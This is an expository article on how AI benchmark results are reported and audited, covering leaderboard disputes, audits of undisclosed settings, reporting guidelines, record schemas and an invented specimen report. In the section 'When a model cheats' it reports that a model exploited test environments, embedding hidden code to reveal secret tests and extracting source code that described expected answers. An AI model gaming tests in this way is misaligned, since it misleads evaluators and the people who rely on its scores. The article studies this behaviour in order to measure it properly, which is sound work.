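Faisal also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model to reach 100%. The community leaderboard already listed Tycho, a July entry whose developers reported 100.0% on the public games for $2,986. Both statements can be true, because ARC Prize recognises only scores it has verified on hidden tests. Anyone who calls a system the first therefore has to specify which set of games it played and who checked the score.

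### One model, three scores on CORE-Bench

Leaderboard operators sometimes find that their own scores depend on unreported details. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8%. When the Princeton team then graded the answers by hand, the score rose to 95.5%.

The new scaffold added 35.6 points, raising the score from 42.2% to 77.8%, and manual grading added another 17.7, bringing it to 95.5%. If the benchmark has 45 tasks, the grading errors affected about eight of them. The final score supports the team's decision to declare the benchmark solved. At 42.2% the benchmark would have seemed far from solved, and 77.8% would still have left room for better agents.

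Princeton University now shows the automatic and manual scores together, but among the leading entries it does so only for Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is next on the list, with an automatic score of 62.2%. Opus 4.5's manual score of 95.5% is 33 points higher, but about half of that lead comes from the manual grading. The automatic scores, which differ by 15.6 points, are the fairer comparison until someone regrades Sonnet's answers as well.

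### When a model cheats

A score also depends on what the testers count as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating.

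METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold.

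Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails the other 40. Its score is 60% if the testers count cheating as success and 50% if they count it as failure. If they drop the 10 tasks on which it cheated, its score is 50 out of 90, or 56%. Cheating that nobody detects counts as success under all three rules, so a report also needs to explain how the testers looked for it.

METR believes a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate METR observed may not hold in other setups. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Both facts are relevant to judging its independence, although OpenAI did approve the post with an unflattering result in it.

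## Audits of what published reports leave out

Several research groups have compared published results or papers with checklists to measure how often reports omit details like those behind the disputed scores. Their counts depend heavily on which sources they checked and how much information they accepted as disclosure.

### A database of published results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from the collection that Batzner and colleagues describe, which puts results from harnesses, leaderboards and outside contributors into one format. The researchers grouped them into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, then checked whether each combination came with the minimum settings needed for a rerun. For most benchmarks, these were the temperature and the maximum number of tokens,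 and agent benchmarks also required the evaluation plan and its limits.

At least one of these details was missing for 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%, and none of the agent results included a plan or limits. The list leaves out seeds and hardware, so even a result that includes every listed detail may be hard to reproduce.

In 180 cases, both the developer and an independent tester had reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' records contained 0.0%. Because each pair of results covers the same benchmark, the gap cannot be due to the two groups choosing different benchmarks. But the developers' average may be exactly zero partly because of how the database was compiled. If a developer gave the settings in a technical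 report and someone copied only the score into the database, the settings would still be recorded as missing.

Two records quoted in the paper show how this can happen. The company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, and the record gives the score, the harness and its version but leaves the model's settings blank. In a record from Stanford's HELM, the harness version is "unknown", although Stanford published every raw prompt and prediction for its MMLU leaderboard. Some models also do not let testers set the temperature, so a blank there may not be an omission. The 96.5% describes what a reader can see in the database and is therefore only an upper limit on the share of these combinations whose settings nobody published.

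Reuel and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark was documented, using 28 fields for details such as its purpose, scoring and limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. This mostly reflects a gap in the researchers' own sources. Most of the documentation comes from cards that a language model writes from a benchmark's paper and online repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark without a card could therefore score low even if its paper was thorough, and the median benchmark was almost certainly one of these, since two-thirds had no card.

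Results can also be poorly documented even when the benchmark itself is well documented. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, had 26 of the 28 fields filled, but 98% of its 5,079 results lacked a basic setting.

### How often published scores disagree

Readers can rarely check one organisation's score against another's, because 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

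The remaining 1.8% is about 900 pairs. Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement when scores differed by more than 5%. They found disagreements in 7.2% of the pairs, or about 65, and in 94 of 181 "metric groups", or 51.9%. A metric group contains scores from at least two organisations on the same metric, and one pair can have several groups.

The paper calls the two rates equivalent, but they have different denominators. The 181 groups can belong to at most 181 pairs, so at least about 700 of the 900 pairs apparently had no scores that the software could compare. The organisations may have reported different metrics or different parts of the benchmark. The 7.2% rate includes those pairs as if their scores agreed. The 51.9% rate is a better measure of how often two published scores for the same thing differ, although it is based on few cases.

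The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose it means five percentage points, and two organisations test one model with identical settings on the same 100 items, with one answer per item. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, randomness in the answers alone gives each score a standard error of 4.1 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard error of 5.8 points, so chance would trigger the flag about 39% of the time. On 1,000 items, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The threshold can also miss real differences on large benchmarks. A three-point gap on 10,000 items would almost certainly reflect a real difference between the tests, but it would be too small to trigger the flag.

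Some disagreements between reported scores are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The gap was larger on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%, but they may have tested different models, because Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes. The software that matches names across sources can also create a false disagreement by making a wrong match. In a check, it matched 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

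### Twelve papers and one reader

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading the original papers. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this on a small scale in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had earlier tried to choose between two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. The reports used different scaffolds, and neither gave enough information to tell whether the scores were comparable.

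They then examined twelve papers from before 2025. Eight introduced agent benchmarks and four introduced static ones, in which a model answers fixed questions without acting in an environment. The auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields and averaged the scores.

| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
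| Scaffold, tools, limits and software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model and its settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The second field, which applies only to agents, raises the agent average. Agent papers score 0.44 in this field, which is above their average, and would score 0.36 without it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest instead that the field pulls the average down. The gap comes from cost, the description of the benchmark and the counts of failures. No agent paper got full marks in the second field, because none gave a digest, a code that identifies the exact contents of a software environment. Some gave a tag instead, but maintainers can later attach the same tag to different contents.

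One person did the scoring in a single pass, and the rules left room for judgement. For example, AgentBench received full marks for its settings although it does not name the software that ran the open models, while SWE-bench lost half a point for the same omission. MBPP, a static coding benchmark, received full marks for cost because it reported the computing used for training. SWE-bench also reported its training time, 20 hours on four graphics processors, but received zero because it gave no cost for running the models. Uneven scoring therefore explains at least part of the gap between agent and static benchmarks in their scores for reporting cost.

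### Cost

That audit reported that none of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models in any form, but at least one did. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on 75 Kaggle data science competitions, states in its limitations section that one run takes 1,800 hours on graphics processors. OpenAI's o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per run, according to the same section.

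The web version of the *MLE-bench* paper failed to load, so the auditor scored the benchmark from the abstract and the code repository. OSWorld's score has the same weakness. The audit's rules accept token counts as full disclosure of cost. If the full *MLE-bench* paper gives them, the agent average would rise only from 0.38 to 0.40, but the claim that no agent paper reports cost would be wrong. AgentBench gives the approximate number of calls to the model, and the auditor considered awarding half a point for this but settled on zero.

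*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit of whether existing tests could help governments choose agents. It covered about 1,300 papers, found by searching for the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", and used an open language model to classify the full texts. The model classified 20.7% of the papers as reporting cost and 1.9% as reporting fairness, meaning whether an agent works equally well for different groups of people. It classified 77.6% as reporting neither and a single paper as reporting both.

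The two audits do not clearly contradict each other. If 20.7% of papers report cost, about 16% of random samples of eight papers would include none that report it. The eight papers also came from well-known benchmarks rather than a random sample.

To check the language model, Rystrøm and colleagues had experts label 54 papers, with two experts per paper. The model agreed perfectly with the experts about whether papers reported cost. However, its published rates are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the comparison covered 33 papers and that only two of them reported cost, so the perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The experts agreed less well with each other about cost reporting, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

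### Model versions, dates and settings

Many published scores come from papers that apply existing models to a field such as medicine or law, instead of introducing a benchmark. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied 18,574 such papers from 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to extract information from every title and abstract, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. They proposed a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, in response to what they found.

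In the full texts, 71.9% of papers described how they prompted the model. Only 21.2% of papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and 5.6% of papers that tested a model able to use tools stated whether it had access to any. Of all 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18%) gave every setting that applied to their model. The rate was 0.60% for papers from 2023 and 3.00% for those from 2026, so reporting may be improving.

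Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Dates matter because companies change the model behind a product name. Gringras and Salahshoor classified 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 207 of these papers named such a model. Most of the others mentioned "ChatGPT" without a version, which the researchers assumed meant a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023.

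The missing dates make it difficult to tell how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time, which was the researchers' main question. They measured the lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. When a paper gave no date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, which produced a median lag of 10.45 points. Assuming no delay gives 14.84 points, and assuming a year gives 3.83. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median was 3.52. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the estimate clearly depends on the test date, which most papers could have stated briefly.

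Reporting was much better in a narrower sample of 159 papers from leading medical journals. Ko and colleagues (2025), cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 96.9% of the papers gave the model version, 50.9% gave the date of the test and 49.1% gave the exact prompt. The choice of journals probably explains part of the difference. Practice also varies by field. In the larger audit, 28% of medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers.

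*Frontier Lag* could obtain full text for only a quarter of its papers, and it estimates that its search found about 60% of the relevant papers on two large topics. Only 2.2% of abstracts mentioned whether reasoning was on, about a tenth of the rate in full texts. Abstracts leave out most methods, so this figure is a poor measure of what researchers disclose. The omission still matters to people who read only abstracts, especially since an estimated 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

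### Definitions, metrics and statistics

These audits of settings and cost reveal little about whether reports explain what a benchmark measures or how uncertain its scores are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined both questions in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and used a language model to exclude irrelevant papers. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models.

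Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability or behaviour they meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a definition that the reviewers thought most people would accept. Readers of the others may not know what the scores measure.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is harder to fix after publication because of how benchmark items are chosen. Miller calculates intervals by treating the items as a random draw from a larger population, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even some of their items, and about 39% relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to obtain. A reader can calculate an interval for a benchmark built from such data, but it is unclear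 which wider population of questions the interval describes.

A second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, and the two reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a similar scale. It is probably easier to judge whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether a definition is contested, so the 16.0% may be more reliable than the 47.8%. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

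Researchers had looked for similar gaps before language models became widespread. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) analyzed results from 3,867 papers published between 2000 and June 2020. According to VentureBeat, it covered 32,209 results on 2,298 datasets, and 77.2% of the datasets had results for only one metric. Accuracy was the most common metric, and 83.1% of the datasets that used it had results for no other metric. Accuracy alone can mislead when one answer is much more common than the rest, as in FLARE's loan task.

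The study also found ambiguous metric names. "AUC" means the area under a curve, but papers did not always specify which of two common curves. Other papers reported ROUGE, a measure of how closely a generated text matches a reference, without naming the variant. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, so some papers may have reported metrics that the site left out. The *Evaluation Cards* figures have the same weakness.

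*BetterBench* (2024), an earlier project led by Reuel, scored the benchmarks themselves on their validity and documentation. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe it as testing whether a benchmark is "a good ruler", whereas they wanted to know what happened during a particular measurement.

### Which part of a report is missing most

Volz and Naujoks proposed that a report have three parts: the problem, the complexity of the solution, and the performance. These parts give a way to compare the audits.

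| Part | Detail | Share that gave it | Where the auditors looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 445 benchmark papers |
| Solution | Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% | 524 full texts |
| Solution | Cost | 20.7% | About 1,300 agent benchmark papers |
| Solution | Date of the test, which helps to identify the model | 18.4% | 4,757 full texts |
| Solution | Temperature | 6.1% | 50,461 database entries |
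| Solution | Every applicable setting | 1.2% | 3,052 full texts |
| Performance | Uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 16.0% | 445 benchmark papers |
| Performance | More than one metric | 22.8% | 2,298 datasets, up to 2020 |

The complexity of the solution appears to be the part that reports most often leave incomplete. Reporting on the statistical side of performance is only slightly more complete, at 16.0%, which is lower than the rate for cost. But these figures come from different samples, and no audit measured all three parts well on the same papers. For example, the five fields that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used do not include confidence intervals.

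Reports describe the problem best, partly because that standard is easier to meet. A paper needs only a definition to count towards the 78.2%. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the exact version, subset and grader, the agent papers averaged 0.56.

Different standards can also make the same paper look better or worse. Seven of the eight agent papers received at least half marks for reporting their settings, whereas only 6.1% of the entries in the *Evaluation Cards* database included a temperature. The SWE-bench paper earned half marks partly because it states that its models used "greedy decoding", which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. A database with a numeric temperature field would show a blank unless someone converted that phrase to a zero.

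None of these audits tested whether the reported benchmark scores were right. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements about methods in the twelve papers they audited, and they did not rerun any experiments. A careful study can get a low completeness score if it leaves out details. Full marks don't rule out the wrong benchmark or a model that saw the answers in training. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

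The *MLE-bench* paper shows why disclosing a problem is useful even if the problem remains. It compares agents with the people who entered the original Kaggle competitions, but discloses that the benchmark's developers divided the data differently and rewrote the grading code. They tried to keep the results consistent with the original rankings. Readers who know this can be more cautious about a close comparison between an agent and a human medallist.

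## Guidelines and checklists, and whether they change practice

In 1979, Harlan Crowder, Ron Dembo and John Mulvey published guidelines for reporting tests of mathematical software. In 1995, Richard Barr and colleagues did the same for heuristics, which are programs that look for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. Both groups asked researchers to describe the test problems, the machine and the running time, and to analyse the results statistically. Barr and colleagues also suggested comparing the time a program needs to get within 5% of its best result with the time it needs to reach that result. Volz and Naujoks' three-part report covers many of the same topics.

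### What current guidance asks for

NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, has required authors to include a checklist with every paper since 2021. Authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short reason. An answer of "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection. One question is about error bars. Authors should explain which source of variation the bars cover and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Another question is about the type of processor, the memory and the running time of each experiment. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the published experiments, for example on failed attempts.

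Government bodies have written guidance specifically for testing language models. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI wants testers to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims beyond a benchmark's scope.

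The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Best Practice*, is for third-party testers who use existing benchmarks. It still refers readers to NIST's January draft, not to a final version. The AAIMES Network guide to reporting, which the Canadian government published, belongs to a separate series by members of the same network.

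The table compares these documents with two formats for machine-readable records, which the next part explains.

| Guidance | Problem | System and cost | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Data used for training and testing | Settings, processor, memory, running time, total computing | Error bars and what they cover |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Objective, and what the benchmark measures | Protocol settings; control of testing costs | Confidence intervals or standard errors; item-level results |
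| International network's practices | Objective, ability measured, scoring | Model version, provider, reasoning effort, safeguards; control of testing costs | Number of attempts, uncertainty, rule for combining results |
| Canadian guide | Intended use, test data, metric | Model version, settings, prompts | Confidence intervals in almost all reports |
| Every Eval Ever | Benchmark, metric and its range | Model, hosting service, settings | Optional uncertainty and item-level results |
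| Evaluation Cards | Purpose, scoring, limitations | Temperature, token limit; plan and limits for agents | Disagreements between organisations' scores |

The main gap is that neither the network's practices nor the Canadian guide recommends publishing how many tokens or how much money the tested system used per task. The network treats cost as something testers should control when they design a test, for example by choosing fewer items. This guidance would therefore only partly correct the omissions that the audits found.

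The government documents agree on most other points, but they are not independent. The network built its document on NIST's draft, and the Canadian guide cites both. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that an earlier list of the network's practices reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the practices than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

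The Canadian guide adds that testers should disclose their relationship with the system's developer and say when the test data was written. A question about the current prime minister of Canada, for example, can have a different right answer a year later. The guide also links to a report template from CAISI, but warns that templates have to remain flexible.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more general standards. An appendix on safety and security requires tests to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network's summary. External validity means that test results also hold under real conditions. Reproducibility depends on many of the details in the table, since nobody can repeat a test without its prompts, settings and limits.

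Other guidance is narrower. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, provides examples of good reporting and a three-page template. It also helps outsiders judge whether a developer has given enough detail. The eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues are mainly for people who build benchmarks. They include defining the ability being tested, preparing for test items that leak, comparing models statistically and analysing errors.

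Gringras and Salahshoor designed VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist, for applied papers like those in their audit. Medical researchers already had checklists for clinical trials, diagnostic tests and prediction models. TRIPOD-LLM, the version for predictions made with language models, has 19 main items and 50 subitems. But none of these checklists covers the common case in which researchers give a model medical questions and count the right answers. VERSIO-AI covers that case and can also supplement the older lists. Gringras and Salahshoor opened their proposal to public comment for 60 days.

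### Records that software can read

A checklist at the end of a paper helps someone who reads that paper, but it is of little use for comparing thousands of results. Batzner and colleagues therefore designed Every Eval Ever as a schema, which is a fixed set of labelled fields that software can check and search. Each record describes one run in up to five blocks:

- *Source:* who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score.
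- *Model:* its name, and the service or local software that ran it.
- *Settings:* the temperature, number of samples and similar choices.
- *Results:* each score with its metric and, if available, its uncertainty.
- *Items:* an optional file with the prompts, answers and individual scores.

The results block also records whether higher or lower scores are better. A score of 0.31 may be good on a test of offensive language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. When contributors do not know a setting, they leave it out and the record shows that it is missing, so readers do not mistake the software's default for the value the testers used.

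Each run gets its own identifier, even if its listed settings match another run's, because the two may differ in some unlisted way. Contributors can't edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, but they can publish a correction or retraction. If two testers report different scores for the same model, the database keeps both. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 aggregate results.

Copying all this by hand would take too long, so the project provides converters for the output of three popular harnesses. A validator then checks that each record has the required fields and the right data types. It can catch a missing score or a word where a number belongs, but not a plausible number that someone copied incorrectly.

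About 150 researchers commented on the schema. A detail got its own field only if at least one existing tool or publication already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. This keeps the schema practical, but an important detail that nobody yet reports can go only in a general field for extra information, where software will have trouble comparing it.

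Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, combine these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The researchers started with 730 recommendations from 52 papers, then interviewed testers, engineers and policy staff. Their software gives each score a five-level path: benchmark family, composite index (if any), benchmark, part of the benchmark, and metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" can be traced to an accuracy score that Artificial Analysis published for one part of MATH-500. The card shows which basic settings are missing, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other organisations' scores differ.

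Evaluation Cards omit decisions that have no public trace, such as what the testers planned before they began. Reuel and colleagues leave these to preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan in advance. The International Network considers this best practice and suggests writing the experiments and a draft of the report before testing the model. Without a plan, readers cannot tell, even from a complete card, whether the testers tried six metrics and published the most favourable one.

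### The same prompt or the best prompt

Testers disagree about whether every model should get identical instructions. The International Network says testers should always score all models by the same rules, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know how models respond to a particular prompt has to keep it fixed, while one who wants to know what each model can do should look for a prompt that suits it, because a poor result may otherwise reflect the prompt.

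When each model has its own prompt, a tester who works harder on one model's prompt will probably raise that model's score. The network therefore advises testers to record every version they try and to tune prompts on items that aren't in the final test. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

Splitting a small benchmark in these proportions makes the final score less precise. If a model solves 80% of items and answers each once, the standard error is 4 points on 100 items and 8 points on 25. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items matters more. A tester with a small benchmark would do better to tune on similar items from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

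Publishing both a result with a common prompt and a tuned result, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses, serves more readers than publishing only one. The first shows how the models handle the same instructions, and the second shows what a customer might achieve with some effort. Testers should do the same amount of tuning for each model and report how much they did.

The network also recommends that testers compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, because a hosting service may be running a faulty or compressed version of the model. This is sensible, but it could introduce a bias, because testers who look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer will miss errors that happen to produce agreement. They can reduce this bias by also checking a sample of unsurprising results.

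### Complete or partial records

Batzner and colleagues require few fields and accept partial records, because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. Reuel and colleagues also call their format permissive and do not expect testers to fill every field. Accepting partial records is the only practical policy for old results, since the people who ran the tests may no longer know the settings. However, it also lets contributors of new results omit settings they could find in a minute, such as the temperature.

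NeurIPS requires an answer to every question on its checklist but allows the answer to be "no". Databases could do the same for new results by requiring an entry in every important field and accepting "unknown", "withheld" or "not adjustable". Readers would then know why a value was missing, which they could not tell from the blank fields in the audited database.

### Open or withheld test items

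Publishing every item and answer lets others check a result, but developers may then train models on the items, deliberately or by accident. Some items, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons, are also dangerous to publish.

The AAIMES Network guide recommends openness by default, with different levels of access for the public, trusted bodies and the system's developer. For dangerous material, testers should publish how they built and checked the data, perhaps with some made-up examples, and share the actual items only with vetted recipients who need them. For example, they could share a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) with the model's developer and government institutes but leave it out of a public paper.

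A private set of items can reveal leaks, but the guide treats its size as an open question. Suppose a tester randomly divides 1,000 items into 800 public and 200 private ones, and a model would solve 80% of either set if none had leaked. With one answer per item, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 3.2 points. By the formula for planning a comparison, the tester can reliably detect a leak only if it raises the public score by about 9 points. With 500 items in each set, a rise of about 7 points is enough.

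Even a large private set only measures the effect of the leak. The public score stays inflated, and developers can use the published items to generate similar ones for training. The guide therefore concludes that withholding a few items does little to prevent contamination and that testers would have to withhold a large proportion.

NIST has begun to supply private tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will initially test models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

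Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers found and repaired defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks because they could inspect the tasks. Researchers at Princeton University want testers to publish transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. Using transcripts of customer-service tests, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which no accuracy score would have revealed. But a transcript usually contains the task, so publishing the transcript also reveals the task.

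The Princeton team uses encryption, but this prevents only automatic collection. An organisation that keeps its benchmark items private could let an independent group inspect them and publish its findings, then release the items when it retires the test. In any case, the report should state what the testers withheld, why they withheld it, and who has checked it.

### What a small team can afford

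More complete reporting takes time and sometimes money. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists demand a lot of concentration and make several teams write the same information again. The International Network accepts that third-party testers may have to prioritize some practices, but does not specify which.

Much of the burden comes from running extra experiments rather than describing those already done. Researchers at Princeton University want several runs per task to be a basic requirement, whereas the NIST draft treats the number of runs as an optional setting that trades cost against uncertainty. Attempts on the Princeton agent leaderboard cost an average of $1.84 each. At that price, one run of a 100-task benchmark would cost $184, and five runs would cost $920. Five runs under each of four conditions, such as normal operation, reworded requests, altered data and failing tools, would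 cost $3,680.

The model version, settings, token counts and item scores are usually already in the evaluation harness's logs. Exporting them costs almost nothing, and others can use the item scores to calculate a standard error or make a paired comparison. A small team should publish these first and spend any remaining money on repeated runs. If it can afford only one run, it should say so and avoid claims about consistency across runs.

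Standard forms might reduce the work further. NIST is also drafting voluntary templates for documenting AI systems and data (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*). In its draft documentation standard, NIST reports that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect common practices to save time, effort and expertise. Any saving will depend on whether companies can use one form for several purposes or have to complete it as well as their existing forms.

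The AAIMES Network guide suggests matching the amount of disclosure to a system's risk and potential impact. This makes sense for expensive experiments, but it is a poor reason to omit a model's version from any report.

### Whether checklists change what authors disclose

NeurIPS introduced its first reproducibility checklist in 2019. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who organised the programme, reported that nearly 75% of accepted papers that year came with code, compared with about 50% the year before. The programme also included a policy encouraging authors to submit code and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers, either of which may have caused the increase instead of the checklist. Authors can also satisfy a checklist without adding information. For example, 36% answered that error bars did not apply to their results.

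Language-research conferences adopted a similar checklist in 2020. Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge later analysed 10,405 responses and found that papers gave more information about efficiency, settings and summary statistics after the checklist was introduced. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Only 46% of submissions promised to release code, and reviewers rated their reproducibility 8% higher than the rest.

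The link between "yes" answers and acceptance does not show that the checklist improved the papers, because careful researchers probably do better work and also have more to report. The comparison over time is stronger evidence, but reporting may have been improving anyway. In the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited, the share that reported every applicable setting rose between 2023 and 2026, before authors could have used VERSIO-AI. If VERSIO-AI had appeared in 2024, someone who simply compared earlier and later papers might have credited it with the whole increase.

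Medicine has more evidence because its checklists are older. A 2012 review by Lucy Turner and colleagues covered CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials. Trials in journals that endorsed it had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Endorsement may not be the cause, because journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors.

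In an experiment at PLOS ONE, Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups and asked authors in one group to complete the ARRIVE checklist. No paper in either group fully complied with the guidelines. The request improved compliance with only one item, the description of how the animals were kept, which 74.1% of papers met in the checklist group and 52.1% in the other. Because manuscripts were assigned at random, the study is good evidence that merely asking for a checklist has little effect. It does not rule out a larger effect if editors check the answers and return incomplete papers.

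A conference could run the same kind of experiment on AI papers. Bean and colleagues found that 16% of benchmark papers report uncertainty or a statistical test. If that rate held at the conference and a checked requirement raised it to 26%, the organisers would need about 260 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They should judge success by reading the papers, since a "yes" on the form shows only what the authors believe they reported.

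Developers' disclosures give little reason to expect that publishing more guidelines will be enough to change practice. Reuel and colleagues write that documentation that requires testers to fill in new forms "has historically not been widely taken up". The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose about their models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 over two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite. Changes in the companies or questions covered could explain part of the fall, but the fall is hard to reconcile with a general improvement in disclosure.

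Gringras and Salahshoor propose that editors and reviewers enforce their checklist, and that funders make disclosure a condition of grants and pay for access to current models. Batzner and colleagues try to make disclosure easier with converters. The PLOS ONE result supports trying something stronger than a request, but nobody has compared these two approaches in an experiment. They can also be combined, since editors can enforce a requirement more easily if software can check it.

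### A specimen report

The agent, model, benchmarks and results in this example are invented. Heron 1.4 is a scaffold that makes a model write a plan before it acts. Its developers compare it with a plain loop, which gives the same model the same tools but no planning step.

**Problem.** The developers test whether Heron's planning step improves performance on two kinds of office and software work.

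| | Mendwell 1.2 | Deskwright 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 bugs from 40 code repositories | 100 separate office tasks |
| Condition for success | The repaired program passes hidden tests | Files and calendar match the required state |
| Tools | Command line, no internet | Desktop software, no internet |
| Limit per attempt | 4 million tokens, 60 minutes | 4 million tokens, 60 minutes |
| Attempts per item | 5 | 5 |

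**Solution and cost.** Both agents use the 14 October 2026 version of the model Quill-2 through its developer's own service. Reasoning effort is set to high, and users cannot adjust the temperature. Each attempt runs on a machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Heron's prompt includes a debugging procedure that its developers wrote by hand.

| Average per attempt | Heron, Mendwell | Plain loop, Mendwell | Heron, Deskwright | Plain loop, Deskwright |
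|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 300,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Stored input tokens | 1,100,000 | 750,000 | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost | $1.22 | $0.70 | $0.88 | $0.56 |

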